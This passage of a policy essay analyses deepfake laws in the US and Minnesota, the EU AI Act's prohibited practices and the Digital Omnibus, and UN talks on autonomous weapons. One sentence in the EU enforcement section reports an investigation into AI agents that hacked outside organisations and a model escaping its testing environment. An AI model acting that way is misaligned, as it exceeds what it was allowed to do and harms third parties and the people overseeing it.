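Civil-liberties groups including EFF objected that a 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete material before checking it, and that people could send false reports to get lawful material removed. The objection is fair, because a platform faces a penalty for leaving an image up too long but none for removing a lawful one by mistake. A short deadline is still defensible for intimate images, because a wrongful deletion usually does the publisher little harm and a victim cannot wait for a court while the picture spreads through a school.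 That argument would be much weaker for political speech in the week before a vote.

### The Grok scandal and the toolmakers

Around the turn of 2026, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress women and children in other people's photographs. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Not all of these images would count under a law on fake nudity, because "sexualised" is a wider category than nude. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

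Punishing individual users is a slow response to images produced at that speed, and so is removing images on request, because each victim must first find the picture. A rule for the company that runs the tool can prevent all of these images from being made. Minnesota passed such a law, HF 1606, on May 7, 2026, by 197 votes to 1. It forbids companies from offering technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to an image of a person, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. Legislators had been considering a ban since early 2025, so the scandal did not give them the idea, though it must have made the ban harder to oppose. The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply in December.

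Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Saturday Rewind* that SpaceX, which bought xAI this year, had set aside $500 million for potential liabilities. A thousand maximum penalties under the Minnesota law would use up that money.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech by content and sweeps too broadly. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, first on July 31 and again on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day. The attorney general's office, which won, highlights his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the primary reasons as xAI's three-month delay and the absence of irreparable harm. The law has survived its first two hearings without a judge deciding whether it is constitutional.

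AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's suit. The lack of a Section 230 claim makes sense because Section 230 protects a service from liability for content that somebody else provided, and Grok makes these images itself. A toolmaker therefore has weaker protection under Section 230 than a platform, which may be one reason legislators have started to target toolmakers.

### Why courts and parties see the two harms differently

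A law on sexual deepfakes also restricts speech by its content, so it may face the same strict scrutiny as AB 2839. The two kinds of law probably differ in whether less restrictive remedies would work. Election deepfakes harm voters by deceiving them, and a correction or label can undo the deception, at least in principle. A fake nude can humiliate the person in it even if nobody believes it is real, so labels and fact-checks don't undo the harm, and a judge will find fewer alternatives to a ban.

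Some older case law also supports the sexual-image laws. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate images without consent. The ruling helps HF 1606 less than it might seem to, because the law it upheld protected private images from exposure, and a fabricated nude exposes nothing real. A defender of HF 1606 has to rely more on the victim's dignity and the risk of harassment. Federal judges are also free to disagree with a state court about the First Amendment. Still, a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California, whose law touched protected political speech.

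Politicians have more to lose from a ban on election deepfakes than from a ban on fake nudes. Candidates use election deepfakes, mostly against each other, so any rule helps one side more than the other. Campaigns don't need fake nudes, so legislators give up nothing by voting to ban them.

Both parties support punishing people who post fake nudes of their former partners, and nearly everyone in Congress was willing to make platforms delete such images. There is less support for punishing the companies that build the tools. In August 2026, fifteen months after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, his Justice Department filed a statement in court that effectively supported xAI against Minnesota.

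### What each set of laws has passed on

Legislatures copied election deepfake laws from one another, and opponents have brought similar lawsuits against them. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute has challenged such laws in California, Minnesota and Montana. Its July 2026 announcement of the Montana case, *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, cites the California victory as grounds for confidence, and its 2026 reply brief relies on the Hawaii ruling to show that its clients may sue. One district judge's decision does not bind another, but a lawyer in any of the 28 states with labelling laws can now point a judge to three earlier cases. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so a broad ruling in the AB 2655 appeal would bind federal judges in those states and in six other western states.

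If a compulsory label on a political video is compelled speech that must pass strict scrutiny, a general law requiring labels on all AI-made media would face the same scrutiny whenever the media are political, artistic or satirical, even outside elections. The narrow laws have therefore made one kind of wider rule less likely, by prompting a test case that a broader and better-drafted law might have avoided. States can still ban lies about polling places and dates, as Mendez suggested. Powers Gardner and Cleland similarly recommend punishing the deception and leaving the technology alone. Such a law would probably survive in court, but it would not have covered the Texas monologue.

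Sexual-imagery laws first targeted the person who shares an image, then the platform that hosts it, and then the company whose model makes it. Laws on other deepfakes may follow part of that route. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Some senators raised First Amendment concerns that they hoped to settle before a full vote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have made this design familiar to them, but copyright owners have used a similar system of notice and removal since 1998.

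HF 1606 departs further from most deepfake laws, which a company can obey by policing its users. To be safe from a $500,000 penalty for each image, xAI has to make sure that Grok will not produce the image for anyone. That is close to a capability limit, for one narrow kind of output. The law's reach is also narrow, because Minnesota can more easily fine a company that has business to lose in the state than an anonymous app developer abroad or someone who alters a downloadable model on a home computer.

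## Did the EU's prohibited practices strengthen or soften the rest of its AI law?

Unlike Minnesota and San Francisco, the European Union put its bans in a general AI law, as Article 5 of the AI Act. The bans and the wider rules became law together in 2024, so the useful evidence is how lawmakers changed each of them afterwards. In July 2026, a single amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the list of banned practices from eight to ten and delayed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more.

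### What Article 5 forbids

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current list:

| Practice | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies only if it distorts their behaviour and does, or probably will do, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same harm requirement |
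| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
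| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, or police categorising biometric data |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three permitted purposes, with conditions |
| Making realistic intimate images of real people without consent (new) | Suppliers with adequate safeguards may sell general tools |
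| Making child sexual abuse material (new) | Same safeguards rule; some defences under national law |

Police may scan the faces of passers-by in real time to find missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also do so to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law that allows such scans, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start scanning and ask for approval within 24 hours, but must delete the results if the request is refused.

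For the police, the rule on live face scanning is closer to a licence with strict conditions than to San Francisco's ban. It covers only use, while the other prohibitions also cover sale, so companies can still sell live face-scanning systems in Europe. A shop that installs one is subject to data protection law rather than Article 5.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion applies to the bans too, so a private contractor could run a forbidden kind of system for an intelligence service. The exclusion would end once the police also used that system against ordinary crime, but outsiders will seldom be able to check what a security service uses a system for.

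The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. An employer may not use software that claims to read boredom or anger in a worker's face, but a border guard may use the same software on an asylum seeker because the Act classes it as high-risk in other settings.

### From four bans to eight

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained four bans: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. For emotion recognition, the draft mainly required that people be told it was being used. Campaigners objected that this would legitimise a practice with little scientific basis. Emotion recognition relies on the theory that each inner state has a uniform outward expression, which scientists have repeatedly rejected. Hartzog and colleagues likewise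 object that half measures in general legitimise the practices they regulate. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, traces how a large coalition pressed the objection to emotion recognition.

The campaign worked in part. The adopted Act added bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, on untargeted face scraping, on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data and on predicting crime by profiling individuals. It also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies.

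In June 2023, the European Parliament had voted for much broader bans. Its version would have banned live face scanning without exceptions, stopped police and border guards from using emotion recognition, and covered place-based predictive policing, which sends patrols to neighbourhoods instead of rating individuals. All of these provisions were dropped in negotiations with national governments. Sharma adds that the final Act does not address software that predicts people's gender identity and leaves relatively open exemptions for law enforcement.

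In the EU, the proposal for a general AI law came first. It was open for amendment for three years, so campaigners could add bans that would have had little chance as separate bills. This is the reverse of the wedge story, in which a narrow ban is passed first and then used to win a general law.

### Eighteen months without an enforcer

In February 2025, when the bans took effect, the Commission approved guidelines on them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding but useful for their examples. The rules on enforcing the bans did not apply until August 2, 2026, so for eighteen months a company could break Article 5 without risking a fine under the Act.

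National governments were also slow. They had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

Since August, companies that break Article 5 have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses the limit is the lower of the two, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* explains. A two-person company that earns €1 million a year from an app that digitally undresses people in photographs would risk a fine of at most €70,000, although an authority can also order the app off the market.

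Many web pages report fines for prohibited practices, but neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced one by early December 2026. The lack of fines after four months proves little. The first large fine under the EU's data protection regulation, France's €50 million penalty against Google, came about eight months after that law took effect.

The first real test of the Act's enforcement concerns the makers of general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment, presumably because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Article 5 bans, which campaigners fought over for years, have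 not yet led to a major case.

### Hungary and the word "live"

In March 2025, six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed gatherings that breach the country's child-protection law, which in practice meant Budapest Pride. It also let the police use facial recognition to identify attendees, who risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

If police had scanned the marchers live, the exceptions in Article 5 would not have allowed it. Joining a banned march is a petty offence, not a listed crime with a four-year maximum sentence. National security would also have been a weak justification, because the police use the same system for ordinary offences.

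Article 5 bans only live identification, so Hungarian officials had one remaining defence. They could say that police would photograph the crowd and have the images compared with a database afterwards. Civil-liberties groups answered that a quick comparison is effectively live. The Act's definition supports them to some extent, because it includes "limited short delays" to prevent this kind of evasion, but it sets no limit in minutes or hours.

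No court settled the matter. By most estimates, between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched at Budapest Pride in June 2025, and the police then said they would not pursue participants. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than Article 5 did. No authority could yet impose fines under the Act, and the Commission, which could have taken Hungary to the EU's court, was still assessing Hungary's law.

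Hungary's case also shows how much a ban may depend on the wider rules around it. The Act classes delayed identification as high-risk. Police who search for a suspect this way must get approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, and they may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime. These rules would have closed much of the gap in the ban from August 2026, but they are among the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Until then, a government can avoid the ban by arguing that its face scans are not live, and it does not have to meet these safeguards.

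### The Commission's first review

The European Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. It published its first review, the *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on May 20, 2026. The Commission considered a practice a candidate for a ban only if it undermines EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 doesn't already cover, and only if other EU laws still leave a gap.

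Adding a ban is also harder than adding a high-risk use. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, within the list's existing fields, but changing the bans in Article 5 requires new legislation.

The Commission drew on three kinds of evidence:

- **Governments.** Most of the member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They said they had too little experience with the bans to judge. One suggested banning AI systems intended for making malware, but the Commission thought existing law probably covered them.
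- **A public consultation.** It drew 547 responses in the summer of 2025, and slightly more than 10% of them asked for further bans.
- **Reported incidents.** Officials screened 3,791 from a database run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, covering January 2024 to May 2025. They examined about 30% closely, and some two-thirds of those seemed relevant to the bans.

The 10% figure is a weak measure of what people want. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question about bans as satisfied with the list. Companies sent 150 of the responses, more than any other group, and civil society organisations sent 56.

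The review found one definite gap. The bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover tools that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, because these tools don't manipulate the victim into doing anything. The Commission put scams, addictive design and emotion recognition in migration on a watch list.

Its reasoning on emotion recognition is circular in practice. It saw no immediate need for a wider ban because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. But those rules had not started to apply, so they could not yet have failed, and the Digital Omnibus has now delayed any such evidence until at least 2028. Delaying the wider rules can therefore delay new bans too.

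The review did not lead to the new ban either, because by the time it appeared, negotiators had already agreed to fill the gap it described. National governments that had seen no need for change in May 2025 were demanding a ban less than a year later, after the Grok scandal.

### What the nudification ban covers

The new ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It forbids selling or using an AI system to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

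A supplier breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a foreseeable, reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. The older bans on scraping, emotion recognition and biometric sorting apply to systems sold "for this specific purpose". The new ban can also apply to a general image generator whose maker never intended anything sexual, so in effect it adds a safety duty for general tools to a list of forbidden uses. It is more forgiving than Minnesota's law, because a company with good safeguards does not automatically break it when one image gets through.

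The ban on use binds "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo therefore does not breach Article 5, and the victim has to rely on criminal law.

For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of eight women were live on the sites. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait.

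A gateway page makes no images itself, and many of the sites are small and offshore. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to apply the ban to gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover Article 5, but the ban on selling applies only to systems that produce the images without significant technical modification. How far that ban reaches will depend partly on guidelines. The Commission is taking comments on a draft until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI.

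Larger companies may face a more capable enforcer. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, responsible for supervising AI systems when the same company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions such as law enforcement. This probably covers Grok.

### Did the ban buy the delay?

The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. If politicians accepted this because they had a ban to show voters, the nudification ban displaced wider rules in just the way sceptics of narrow bans predict. The order of events is the best evidence on that:

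| Date | Delay of high-risk duties | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | Commission proposes it | Not in the proposal |
| January 2026 | Under negotiation | Spain proposes it; 57 members of Parliament ask for it |
| March 13 | National governments back fixed dates | Governments add it to their position |
| March 26 | Parliament backs the same dates | Parliament adds its own version |
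| April 28 | All sides agree on the dates, but talks fail | Details still in dispute |
| May 7 | Final deal | Final deal |

The Commission proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, and its stated reason, that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, had nothing to do with deepfakes. The negotiators also never clashed over the delay. Oliver Belitz, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, attributes the failure of the April talks to a dispute over how the Act should treat AI inside products that already have their own safety laws (Conventus Law, 2026). Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) also lists the details of the nudification ban as a sticking point, but not the delay.

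There was still a bargain. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* that governments added the ban at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole file. The threat was credible because EU rules require a blocking group to have at least four countries with more than 35% of the Union's population. France, Germany and Spain have about 45% between them, and Slovakia was the fourth country they needed.

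So supporters of the ban used the delay to get the ban passed, rather than supporters of the delay using the ban. Governments that wanted the postponement needed it before August 2, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun, so the ban's supporters had leverage. They also needed a bill already under negotiation, since only legislation can change Article 5. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the Omnibus was "seen as an opportunity" to close the gap (Euronews, 2026). The ban went from Spain's proposal to published law in about six months.

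The trade may still have taken another form, with members of Parliament who disliked the delay voting for the package because of the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the final vote in June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Without the ban, at least 183 supporters would have had to vote against the text instead to defeat it. I can't rule out that some would have, but nearly half of them is a lot to attribute to one clause, and 23 members had abstained in March on a text that contained both the ban and the delay.

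The ban may still have weakened the wider rules if its supporters gave up other goals to get it. The four governments seem to have given up almost nothing. Nothing suggests that they would have used their votes to resist the delay, and Germany was pressing for more relief. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that the final deal exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, a key German demand.

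Campaigners had more to lose, but at least one coalition, led by the children's rights group 5Rights, both sought the ban and defended transparency duties for high-risk systems. The final deal kept a rule the Commission had wanted to drop, which requires suppliers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category.

Other campaigners thought the ban made a bad law look better. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warned that "a headline ban should not distract from the wider reality" of delayed safeguards and new loopholes. The way politicians promoted the package lends this view some support. In the ECR Group's *Nudifier ban adopted but AI omnibus falls short on simplification*, Assita Kanko, a negotiator for the conservative group, called the longer deadlines better than nothing, especially in combination with the ban. Parliament's press releases also put the delay and the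 ban side by side in their headlines. This evidence supports the claim that the ban made the delay easier to defend, but not that it caused the delay.

The precedent of reopening the Act may matter more in the long run. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), a joint paper by civil society groups, argues that reopening the Act before its main duties had begun will embolden industry lobbyists the next time the EU revisits its digital laws. Supporters of regulation used the Omnibus to add a ban, which made it harder to object in principle to reopening the Act.

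### Copies abroad

Other countries have copied the EU's list of AI bans unevenly. Commentators often expect them to copy EU law, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect.

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 that closely follows the EU's list of prohibited practices. It bans harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring by the state and predicting crime from personality traits, and it limits live biometric identification in public. It goes further than the EU's original list by also banning autonomous weapons and systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material. The EU adopted its own ban on the latter about eighteen months after the Senate vote, as one of two new bans.

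Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 borrows much of the EU's list of banned practices, including manipulation and social scoring, but it bans emotion recognition only when the person has not consented. An employee whose boss asks for consent may not feel free to refuse.

South Korea's general AI law has a category much like the EU's high-risk systems but no list of forbidden practices. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, governments only have to assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Texas passed a law in 2025 with a few bans similar to the EU's but almost none of the EU law's other duties.

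Similar wording is good evidence that drafters read the EU's text. But Brazil and Kazakhstan, like the EU, put their bans in general AI laws. They copied a broad law that contained bans, so their laws aren't evidence that a ban by itself leads to wider rules.

The EU also lets its companies export AI systems that it bans at home. The Act covers systems that companies sell in the Union or whose output people use there, and EDRi lists these exports among the problems that lawmakers have yet to address. For example, a European firm can still sell emotion-recognition software for use on factory workers in a country with no such ban.

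## What has the campaign against autonomous weapons achieved?

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so a ban on autonomous weapons has to come from national law or a treaty. Campaigners have sought a treaty since 2013, and armies have begun to use the weapons in that time. There is now an agreed description of the weapons, support from a majority of governments and a two-year mandate to write an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

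### What a treaty would forbid

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Software identifies a target using data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, and the weapon then fires (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The user decides what kind of target to attack, but may not know who or what the weapon will hit, or where and when.

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has worked within the CCW since 2016. Its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This definition includes weapons few people want to ban, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react.

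Governments also disagreed about how much human choice takes a weapon out of the category. On the last day of the September 2026 talks, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the compromise. According to the UN's transcript, he said that attacking a particular enemy formation picked out by soldiers is different from an attack in which the weapon chooses among a class of objects. With many drones in Ukraine, a pilot selects a vehicle and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Those drones probably fall outside the category, while a drone that patrols a road and attacks any tank it recognises falls inside it.

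The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose but had not adopted them. Under a purpose-based definition, a manufacturer could escape the rules by calling the autonomous mode a backup. But defining systems by what they can do creates a very wide category, which makes military powers more wary of attaching strict rules to it. A bill in the US Congress, S.4697, goes wider still by covering weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets unaided. Because of the "or", the bill, read literally, would cover a drone that spots targets but leaves the firing to a person.

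Because the category is so wide, most supporters of a treaty want to ban only part of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out this two-tier approach in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. Governments would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. This resembles the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions on many others.

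The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why weapons aimed at people belong in the first tier. The laws of war protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk attacking them. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. For the second tier, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

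### From a campaign to a mandate

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and CCW parties agreed that November to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

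At the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in December 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking the negotiations. The United States and Russia preferred a "code of conduct", according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. A campaign statement published by UNA-UK accused a minority of states of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". By 2023, campaigners were urging governments to pursue the issue outside the CCW, as in Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*.

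The UN General Assembly was the obvious alternative, because it decides by vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour. A later resolution opened informal talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots noted that no state could use the consensus rule to block discussion there, and that countries outside the CCW could take part. These resolutions cannot create law, but they showed opponents that discussion could move out of Geneva.

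Counts of the campaign's support vary widely because they measure different things:

| What governments supported | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote | 156 | 2025 |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote | 163 | October 2026 |
| A binding instrument, at any time since monitoring began | 130 | September 2026 |
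| A binding instrument, by the middle of the Review Conference | 98 | November 2026 |
| Negotiations based on the expert group's text | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | September 2026 |

The two votes come from Stop Killer Robots, including its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The count of 98 comes from its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The other two are in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring service.

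Support falls as the request becomes more concrete. The last row still shows the clearest progress, with support rising from 46 governments at the end of 2025 to 70. Those 70 parties make up 55% of the convention's membership, but a single member can block a decision in the CCW.

### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report describes the weapons, requires "control and human judgment" over them, and lists ways to reduce risk. France, which would accept a negotiating mandate, said the report confirmed the approach of prohibiting some systems and regulating others.

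By then the text had lost much of its strength. The December 2025 draft included a paragraph under which governments would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. On September 3 the chair removed it because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The remaining text deals mainly with how armies use the weapons and much less with whether they may build them.

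Further cuts came on the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, which lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Even the summer draft lacked the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and its proposed rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

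The remaining prohibitions add little to existing law. The 2025 draft forbade the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully, but using them was already illegal. The prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit was the most useful, because it spelled out how the old rule against indiscriminate attacks applies to machines that pick their own targets. Turkey, which joined the consensus, put on record that the text's "must" clauses only restate each country's existing duties, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

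Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, called the result far below its expectations but still a solid basis for negotiations. That seems fair. The CCW had failed to produce a shared description in a decade of talks, and the US delegation counted it as one of the group's two main advances. But negotiators who start from this text will also have to negotiate again for things that a previous draft contained.

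### The November compromise

The Review Conference opened on November 16. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (UN News, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Guterres and the ICRC's president had earlier set 2026 as the deadline for concluding one.

Governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

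- **Russia** saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the weapons could make war less harmful to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.
- **The United States** wanted several more years of expert work, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- **India** wanted more time too and warned against stigmatising new technology.
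- **China** asked for a mandate that everyone could accept and did not say whether it should lead to a treaty.
- **Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama** wanted to begin negotiations. Austria said another round of discussion would settle nothing.

Before the conference ended, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). It was also among those opposing a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The parties settled on two years to "elaborate" an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (in a report carried by The New Indian Express) that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones governments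 can regulate instead.

Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. Human Rights Watch called it disappointing, and the headline of Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, is harsher still. The Swiss view has some merit. Under the 2023 mandate, experts were to produce only "elements of an instrument", whereas under the new one they are to produce the instrument itself, with rules due by 2028 according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The same opponents made no such concession in 2021.

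They probably conceded it because they want the subject to stay in the CCW, where they have a veto. Russia told the September meeting that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. The threat of a breakaway treaty gives campaigners some leverage over both. But the new mandate also eases the pressure for such a treaty, because it gives hesitant governments a reason not to break away for two more years.

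Panama mentioned another option. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and seventy parties would be enough. In practice, the conference would still need consensus to adopt the protocol.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners often point to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and the ICRC cites it as proof that governments can prohibit a weapon before it is widely used. The protocol also shows that a forum that decides by consensus can adopt a ban.

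The comparison with blinding lasers is weaker in other respects. Few armies badly wanted them, and the Pentagon renounced them weeks before the protocol passed. Armies have a strong reason to want autonomous weapons, which could work where jamming cuts off a pilot. The ICRC itself writes in its paper that these weapons "are already a reality", so it is too late for a purely preventive ban. The laser protocol was also easy to accept because it bans weapons according to their purpose and leaves range-finders and other military lasers lawful. The expert group has rejected a purpose test for autonomous weapons.

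The laser ban did not lead to anything wider either. More than thirty years later, there is no general treaty on laser weapons, although several militaries are fielding lasers that shoot down drones.

Governments could get around the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW agreed only modest limits on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. They adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines within a year, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after a CCW conference failed to act in 2006. That treaty took 15 months, less than a tenth of the time the campaign against autonomous weapons has lasted so far.

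The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Supporters reply that a ban can still stigmatise a weapon, so that fewer countries buy it and companies stop making it. Trade in anti-personnel mines did shrink to very little. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect on the many countries that import drones.

Autonomous weapons differ from mines in ways that would weaken the effect of a treaty. Mines had maimed thousands of civilians, and campaigners could bring survivors to meetings, but injuries from an autonomous drone look the same as those from a piloted one. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. Many of the countries that banned mines had stocks to destroy, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons will remove few if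 the countries with the most advanced ones stay out.

The war in Ukraine has also put such bans under pressure. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the landmine treaty by early 2026, citing the threat from Russia. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Drafters have reused these treaties' wording, which is the easiest kind of precedent to trace. The landmine treaty defines a mine as something set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses the same three nouns. The paragraph that the chair cut in September would have allowed governments to keep a minimum quantity of forbidden weapons for training and developing countermeasures. Both older treaties contain this exception.

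An idea borrowed from the cluster munition treaty could weaken the case for banning autonomous weapons. The treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each can detect and engage a single target. Its drafters wanted to spare civilians from scattered duds, so they counted a weapon's ability to pick its own target in its favour. Russia now makes much the same argument about autonomous weapons in general.

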